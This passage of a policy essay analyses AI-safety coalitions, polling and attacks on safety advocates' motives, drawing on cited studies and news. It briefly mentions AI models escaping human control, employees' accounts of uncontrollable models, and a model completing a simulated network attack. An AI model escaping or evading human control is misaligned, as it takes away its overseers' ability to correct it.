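Other commenters raised practical objections. Lawsuits might take too long to matter, and they might turn sympathetic employees at AI companies against safety advocates. The most important objection was that royalties could satisfy most artists without reducing the risk of extinction. A company that pays for its training data can still build a model that escapes human control.

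The proposal's author replied that artists want to be asked for consent as well as paid, and that companies would never pay them properly. The Bartz case has since supported the objection, because the authors' side accepted $1.5 billion and Anthropic kept its models. Some authors may well have preferred a veto, but in a class action the named plaintiffs and their lawyers negotiate for everyone who does not opt out. Continuing royalties could weaken the alliance further, because artists whose income rose with a model's sales would have a reason to want the model to spread.

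### When an ally settles

These cases suggest that an ally is reliable only as long as the law's opponents have no cheaper way to meet that ally's own aim. The opponents will look for the smallest concession that makes an ally drop out. For an AI company, paying authors or checking users' ages costs much less than halting the development of a new model.

The rule does not mean that allies are insincere. They will accept a settlement only if it is good enough and they believe it will work. Child-safety groups were wary of the 2026 deal, even though it included a law that many of them had sought for years, because they would have had to give up state protections and the House was offering a weaker version of KOSA.

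#### China hawks and safety researchers

People who want to contain China and people who fear an AI catastrophe both support tighter controls on chips. In 2025 Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, urged the Commerce Department to require location checks on advanced chips and keep model parameters under American control, Transformer reported. Both measures could also make AI safer. Location checks might one day let governments verify an agreement to limit AI training, and protecting parameters from theft keeps criminals, as well as China, from getting dangerous models.

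Safety groups such as Americans for Responsible Innovation also joined hawks that year in supporting the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before selling to China. The Senate included it in its defence bill, but negotiators removed it from the final version. Supporters of pre-empting state AI laws also failed to get their provision into that bill.

China hawks could settle for a ban on chip exports to China that leaves American laboratories alone. If the United States enforced that ban perfectly, hawks would have most of what they wanted, but the danger from American models that worries safety researchers would remain. Many hawks would probably oppose a limit on American training because it would help China catch up.

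Safety researchers could also break the alliance. Some would sell China more chips in return for a verified pause, which hawks would see as surrendering the American lead. The two groups can therefore work together to stop smuggling and theft and to support location checks, but probably not to secure a pause.

#### Data-centre opponents and supporters of a pause

Residents who object to a data centre usually worry about electricity bills, water, noise or land. A developer can address these concerns by paying for grid improvements, using less water or building in another county. Governments have also made concessions: New Jersey has laws to shield households from data centres' power costs, and the White House framework offered to leave zoning to the states. None of these measures would slow AI much.

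Some opponents have broader aims. The AI Now Institute's *Fight Against Attempts to Block States from Regulating AI*, on its data-centre policy website, urges legislators to defend the states' power over AI in general. Political fundraising also brings the causes together. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reports that Guardrails Alliance, a fundraising group formed in June, has support from union members, AI safety researchers and progressives. Public First Action, another group that backs AI safety measures, has run advertisements for Byron Donalds, a Republican candidate for governor of Florida who apparently opposes pre-emption and has proposed federal rules for data centres.

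Supporters of a pause can expect help from these allies in blocking a particular site or defending state laws. They can expect less help with a rule on training, because it would not protect a town's water supply if the data centre stayed open to serve customers.

### A ban on superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act aims to address catastrophic AI risk directly. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who leads the House's progressive caucus, introduced it in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The libertarian magazine Reason objected in November that the ban would criminalise today's AI.

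Sanders has several reasons for wanting to slow AI down. When he called for a national moratorium on data centres in December 2025, he spoke about billionaires' power, job losses, and children who turn to chatbots for company. In a Senate speech a year later, he called AI a "national emergency" and again urged a pause and a ban, as Newsweek reported.

Many people who share his economic worries would settle for less than a ban. Higher taxes on AI companies, protection for workers or a public share of the profits could satisfy them while the companies kept training stronger models. A department with broad powers could also end up spending most of its time on jobs and consumer complaints.

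Casar has since prioritized a narrower measure, a ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. The ban would drop many of the bill's other aims but keep a part that matters greatly for preventing loss of control. Unlike most current rules, it would also apply inside AI laboratories. But it offers much less to workers and parents, so its supporters may have to win votes by arguing from the danger alone.

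### Do broad coalitions win stronger laws?

No study appears to have compared technology laws passed by broad and narrow coalitions. The closest evidence is Geoffrey Lorenz's *Prioritized Interests* (2020), which examined thousands of bills introduced in Congress between 2005 and 2014. It found that committees were more likely to take up a bill if its supporters came from many different industries and causes. The number of supporters and the size of their campaign donations mattered less. This does not show that bills with varied support become strong laws.

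Broad coalitions have had mixed results on recent technology policy. One defeated pre-emption twice in 2025, when its members only had to agree to oppose it. KOSA also had wide support, and the Senate passed it in July 2024 as part of a package, but House Republican leaders let it die, according to Tech Policy Press. Two years later, the House and Senate still disagreed about its central duty. Writing a law requires choices about thresholds, penalties and exemptions, and the coalition can lose a member over each one.

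A narrow coalition can agree on details more easily but may lack the votes to pass them. SB 1047 focused on extreme risks, and the governor vetoed it. SB 53 became law after legislators dropped the strictest duties. There are too few cases to separate the effect of the coalition from that of the bill's contents.

### What voters support

Polls show wide support for AI rules but provide less evidence about the reasons for it. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, surveyed Republican voters in May 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that 79 percent wanted the government to test models for safety before release, and 87 percent wanted it to have the power to block models that threaten national security. The eight-point gap may mean that national security is a more persuasive reason than safety, but it could also reflect the different powers described in the questions.

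In a letter, Representative Doris Matsui (2025) cited a Gallup survey in which 80 percent of American adults, including 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans and independents, wanted the government to maintain rules for "AI safety and data security". Someone who cares only about stolen passwords could support such rules as easily as someone who fears extinction.

Safety advocates can probably talk openly about extreme risks without drawing attention away from the immediate harms that concern their allies. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines about AI to 10,800 people. Participants worried more about immediate harms than about extinction. Headlines about catastrophe increased their concern about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms. The experiments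 did not measure whether people would vote for a stricter law.

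## What do perceived motives do to the credibility of safety advocates?

Opponents can weaken a warning about AI by suggesting a selfish reason for it, and in experiments this works even when the accuser has little credibility. Critics often say that the rules safety advocates propose protect the largest developers, that advocates support chip controls for commercial or nationalist reasons, and that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. Each accusation has some basis, but none shows that a particular law would fail. Advocates take a bigger risk by hiding their main reason for supporting a law than by stating it.

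### How opponents read each other's motives

In *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014) asked each of 285 American Democrats and Republicans to rate, on a seven-point scale, what motivates either their own party or the other one in political conflict. People thought their own party was motivated more by love of its own side (4.5) than by hatred of the other side (3.6), and that the other party was motivated more by hatred (4.6) than by love (3.5). Democrats and Republicans cannot both be right about this. Israelis and Palestinians showed the same pattern in larger surveys, though Palestinians rated their own side's love and hatred almost equally.

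The American result held up in *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias* (Hughes and Stewart, 2025), which repeated the study with two samples of more than 600 people. The effect size, measured by partial eta-squared, was 0.26 in both samples; 0.14 conventionally counts as large. People who felt more threatened by the other party attributed worse motives to it, but did not rate their own party any better.

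The practical consequences seem smaller. In another Israeli sample, Waytz and colleagues found that people who attributed Palestinian violence mainly to hatred were less willing to negotiate, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation. They then offered some of 331 Americans money for judging the other party's motives accurately. Those who weren't offered money rated their opponents at 5.3 for hatred and 3.9 for love, while those who were gave ratings of 4.4 and 4.7. People may normally put little effort into understanding their opponents, although some participants may have guessed which answer would earn the money.

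These studies concern political parties and peoples at war, who have long been enemies. The effect is probably weaker in AI policy, because people who disagree about AI change sides more easily and usually accuse each other of greed or ambition instead of hatred. Even so, a strong feeling that the other side has bad motives is poor evidence that it has them.

### What apparent self-interest does to persuasion

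Politicians who explain an unpopular decision often get less blame for it. In three survey experiments reported in *Can Elites Escape Blame by Explaining Themselves?* (Robison, 2021), people read about politicians who had, for example, voted to cut school spending in their own district or changed sides on gun control. The politicians' explanations often improved people's opinion of them, but the improvement disappeared when a critic suggested an ulterior motive. Credible critics did more damage, but even a partisan critic with little credibility undermined the explanation, often among supporters of the politician's own party.

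Accusations about motive also make scientific claims less credible. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (Barnes, Johnston and colleagues, 2018), 439 American students rated claims by scientists, some followed by a criticism, on a six-point scale. The table shows how far each criticism lowered the ratings, in points and in standard deviations.

| What the students learned | Drop in points | Drop in standard deviations |
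|---|---|---|
| The study had a flaw, such as no control group | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| The scientist had a financial conflict of interest | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| The scientist had made up data in this study | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| The scientist had made up data in an earlier study | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| The scientist's university had low standards | 0.07 | 0.05 |

The first four results did not differ reliably from one another. A conflict of interest therefore did about as much damage as a flaw in the evidence, even though a scientist with one can still be right.

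Suspicion can also make people think harder. *Beware of vested interests* (Gierth and Bromme, 2020) used a kind of table that most people misread. Suppose a table shows that 98 patients recovered on drug A and 49 did not, while 63 recovered on drug B and 21 did not. Drug B has the better recovery rate, 75 percent against 67, but usually only 30 to 40 percent of people see this, because 98 is the largest number. Participants saw a similar table about chocolate milk and memory, along with a tweet that misinterpreted it. They read the table more accurately when the tweet came from a chocolate milk company's lobbyist defending his product than when the lobbyist argued against it. The direction of the argument made no such difference when the tweet came from a scientist or someone who worked for a health insurer.

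The two studies in *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model* showed that, in politics, speakers are more persuasive when a claim conflicts with their leaning. This should help an AI company that asks the government to regulate it. An accuser can remove that advantage by claiming that the company wants the regulation for selfish reasons.

None of these experiments tested arguments about AI laws. Their results probably apply better to voters than to legislators, who deal with the same lobbyists for years and have staff to check what they are told. Barnes and colleagues deliberately chose claims that their participants knew nothing about, and most voters know almost as little when they read about a frontier model.

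### Do safety rules protect the largest developers?

On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that a company shapes regulation to serve itself instead of the public. Sacks also said Anthropic was "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, accused an "AI safety industrial complex" of using California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

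The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing". A week later the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a longer reply. He pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its main duties, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He added that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers. He preferred a single federal standard, but thought AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress.

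Large developers have mostly opposed safety laws, though most should support them if the laws protected large developers. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. Anthropic asked for changes that weakened the bill, then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. A year later, Anthropic was the only major laboratory to back the less strict SB 53, Nolan reports.

A narrower version of the accusation is more plausible, that SB 53 burdens medium-sized rivals more than it burdens Anthropic. Anthropic's revenue was running at $7 billion a year when Amodei wrote his reply. If safety testing costs a company $25 million a year, as Scott Alexander estimated, that is 0.4 percent of Anthropic's revenue, compared with 5 percent for the smallest company subject to all of SB 53's duties. But few companies of that size train models large enough for the law to cover, and spending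 5 percent of revenue would rarely drive one out of business. Anthropic may gain more from its reputation for caution, which helps it sell to banks and governments.

Sacks also exaggerated Anthropic's influence. The Republican governors, attorneys general, parents and musicians who defended state AI laws in 2025 had their own reasons for doing so.

The accusers and defenders had interests too. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and Reid Hoffman, who called Anthropic "one of the good guys", is a partner in a firm that has invested in it. These interests don't affect whether SB 53 reduces catastrophic risk. The better objection to SB 53 is that it lets developers write their own standards, which would be just as good an objection if Anthropic had opposed the law.

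### Is support for chip controls commercial or nationalist?

Anthropic also supports tighter controls on chips for China, which would hold back some of its competitors. In May 2025 an Nvidia spokesperson accused the company of telling "tall tales" about smuggled chips. The next month Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Amodei considered AI so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei denied this.

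Nvidia had at least as much at stake. It reported a $4.5 billion charge because of the ban on its H20 chip, and Huang lobbied President Trump to lift the ban. He argued that America is better off if China depends on American-designed chips than if it has none (Phenomenal World, 2025). Amodei wrote that Anthropic was giving up significant revenue by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control. This is some evidence of sincerity, but the refusal also makes it harder for Chinese developers to copy Anthropic's models.

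Huawei's illegal purchases from TSMC show that Anthropic was right that smuggling is a serious problem, whatever its reasons for raising the issue.

A similar dispute broke out over open-weight models in July 2026, when twenty-five companies signed a letter supporting them and Anthropic did not. Critics accused Anthropic of quietly lobbying to restrict these models in order to hold back Chinese rivals, according to State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic*. Amodei replied that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban". He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and a crackdown on distillation, Capital Brief reports. Such tests could still stop some open-weight releases, because users can strip out the safeguards that might help a closed model pass. Whether stopping a release would be justified depends on what the model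 can do, which a test can establish better than an argument about Anthropic's motives.

#### Should anyone call export controls "AI safety"?

The accusation of nationalism comes partly from within the field. In *Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls "AI Safety"*, Zilan Qian argued that Americans who equate the two make safety work more difficult in China and elsewhere. *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a reply on Substack, recounts some of her examples, in which American researchers shared their work on export controls with Chinese nationals or assumed that Chinese colleagues would support it.

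According to the reply, the mistake comes from reasoning that everyone wants to avoid extinction, the spread of powerful AI makes extinction more likely, and export controls slow that spread, so everyone should support export controls. This reasoning leaves out who keeps the technology. People may agree that few should control powerful AI but disagree about which few, and American researchers tend to assume it should be the United States and its allies. The reply therefore accepts that export controls are political and advises researchers not to expect help from Chinese colleagues. It still holds that the controls reduce the danger, much as stopping the spread of nuclear weapons does.

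Qian is right about the label "safety". Most people understand it as something that benefits everyone, but chip controls delay Chinese developers and not American ones. The US government also gave military and human rights reasons for the controls, so a Chinese researcher who sees them as an attempt to contain China is reading their official purpose correctly. But the researcher would be wrong to assume that every American who supports the controls shares that purpose.

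The label doesn't show whether the controls work. The reply concedes that it was unclear whether Chinese frontier models needed limits, because then-current models seemed well below a dangerous level. That concession is out of date, because Kimi K3 has since completed a simulated attack on a company network. The reply also suggests that the people who negotiate with Chinese laboratories should work for different organisations from those who design the controls. This may preserve some trust between researchers, but it is unlikely to reassure the Chinese government.

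### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

In a 2023 editorial, the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, an article critical of the editorial, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk are not constructive. Some critics also suggest a motive, arguing that such talk suits technology companies because it draws attention away from the harm their products already do.

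The best evidence on public opinion comes from experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, in which headlines about catastrophe did not make people less concerned about immediate harms. Participants read five headlines about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ. They ran the experiment three times in 2024, with 3,000, 3,000 and 4,800 people.

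Headlines about existential risk strengthened people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the first study, they also slightly strengthened the belief that AI could cause immediate harm. But in the second study, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for the large number of tests. It did not appear in the third and largest study, so it may have been due to chance.

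The experiments tested one short exposure, and attention may work differently inside institutions. A voter can worry about two things at once, but a legislature has limited time and a foundation has a fixed budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

Recent American politics gives little support to the idea that attention to catastrophic AI risk crowds out attention to other harms. The White House's proposal of March 2026 would have kept state laws on child safety and fraud while overriding state laws on AI development. Most of the state attorneys general suing OpenAI are concerned with harm to individual users. Concern about catastrophe could still draw research funding away from other harms, because a grant for one subject can leave less for another. Researchers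 could test this by comparing grants for both kinds of research over time.

### Who pays for the argument?

AI companies and their investors are funding both sides of the political campaign. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. Its first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act.

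An offshoot called Build American AI runs ads supporting federal instead of state regulation, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). By August 2026 it had about $50 million in cash and was about to campaign for data centres in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin (Axios, *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states*, 2026). On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which backs AI safety measures.

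The $50 million is twice what Alexander thought a company would spend on safety testing, so the industry's donors are probably less worried about the cost of current laws than about stricter laws later, or about different rules in every state.

Both of these campaigns have commercial backing, so voters cannot choose between them on that basis. They can allow for a sponsor's interest only if they know who the sponsor is. Super PACs have to name their donors, but nonprofits like Build American AI generally do not. Voters face the same problem with undisclosed campaigns, such as one about Chinese AI that Wired reported in May 2026.

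### When a speaker's motive matters

A speaker's motives matter most when nobody else can check the claim. Only a developer's staff can see most of what its unreleased models do, so outsiders have to consider whether the company gains by exaggerating the danger or by hiding it. The employees who described uncontrollable models to Mills had less reason to exaggerate than a company promoting its products, though some wanted training to stop and may have chosen examples that supported stopping it.

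Motive matters much less when the evidence is public. Anyone can read SB 53 to see whom it exempts, or run the same hacking test on two models. In such cases an obvious interest is a good reason to examine the evidence more carefully, as the participants did with the chocolate milk lobbyist, but it is not a substitute for examining it.

People find it hard to separate a claim's accuracy from its source's motives. *The intentions of information sources* reports studies in which participants knew exactly how accurate a series of claims were, but were still more likely to call a claim false if they thought its source meant to deceive. A safety advocate who seems deceptive can therefore lose an argument even when their facts are accurate.

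### Open and borrowed arguments

A safety advocate can argue openly that AI might cause a catastrophe, or can give a reason that the audience already accepts, such as protecting children or competing with China. Giving the more accepted reason is not lying if the advocate believes it, and a person who fears extinction can also care about children. But a parent who hears only about children might have judged the proposal differently after hearing the advocate's main reason.

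Advocates who argue from harms other than the one that most concerns them can win votes they would not win by arguing openly. Hoes and Gilardi found that people consider immediate harms much more likely than existential ones, so an advocate who talks about fraud or job losses starts with a more receptive audience. But legislators will write the law to fit the reason they heard. If they heard about children, they will write age checks, and they will have heard no reason to regulate a model that stays inside the laboratory. An advocate who argues openly can ask for the provisions that address catastrophic risk and explain why a weaker version would not be enough.

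Amodei's reply to Sacks relied heavily on reasons other than catastrophic risk. He wrote about American leadership, start-ups and Anthropic's agreement with the Trump administration, but did not mention extinction or weapons of mass destruction, although SB 53 is partly about such weapons. The omission posed little risk to Anthropic's credibility because the company has discussed these dangers publicly for years. A little-known group that publicly cites only child safety could lose more credibility if a journalist finds that its founders and donors are mainly worried about extinction.

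The damage from such a discovery could outlast the campaign. Suppose, using invented figures, that an advocate persuades 40 percent of undecided listeners by giving the real reason for a policy, 60 percent by hiding it behind a borrowed argument, and 20 percent if caught hiding it. In a single campaign, the borrowed argument persuades more people on average if the chance of discovery is below one half. If discovery also lowers the advocate's success rate by 20 percentage points in each of four later campaigns, the borrowed argument persuades more people overall only if that chance is below one in six.

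For safety advocates the chance is probably higher than that, because they discuss strategy in public. The 2023 proposal to slow AI down by paying for artists' lawsuits appeared on an open forum, where any AI company's lawyer could read it. An artist who learned of the plan only after accepting the money might feel used, even if the lawsuit was a good one.

Discovery also changes the kind of doubt listeners have. *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* distinguishes a source that may deceive on purpose from one that merely has a skewed view. Listeners can allow for a known bias, as they do with a trade union or a chip company. Deception is harder to allow for because they don't know which statements to correct. Advocates also can't escape suspicion by presenting only facts. In an experiment described in *Controversy matters*, people thought a climate scientist was trying to persuade them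 even when the scientist only reported findings.

Advocates can solve part of the problem by stating several reasons at once, since an opponent cannot expose a reason they have already given. The reply to Qian, for example, names both extinction and human rights abuses as grounds for export controls, and admits that the policy creates winners and losers. Robison's results suggest that opponents will still pick out the least flattering reason and call it the real one. A long list can also make people suspect that the advocate wanted the law first and looked for reasons afterwards.

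An advocate's list of reasons for a law is more believable if the advocate explains which reason matters most and which part of the law each one supports. For example, a safety group could tell China hawks that location checks on advanced chips would help stop smuggling, and also that it hopes governments will one day use the checks to verify a joint limit on AI training. Some hawks would then withdraw their support, but they would be more likely to do so, and to distrust the group's next proposal, if they first learned of this hope from an opponent.
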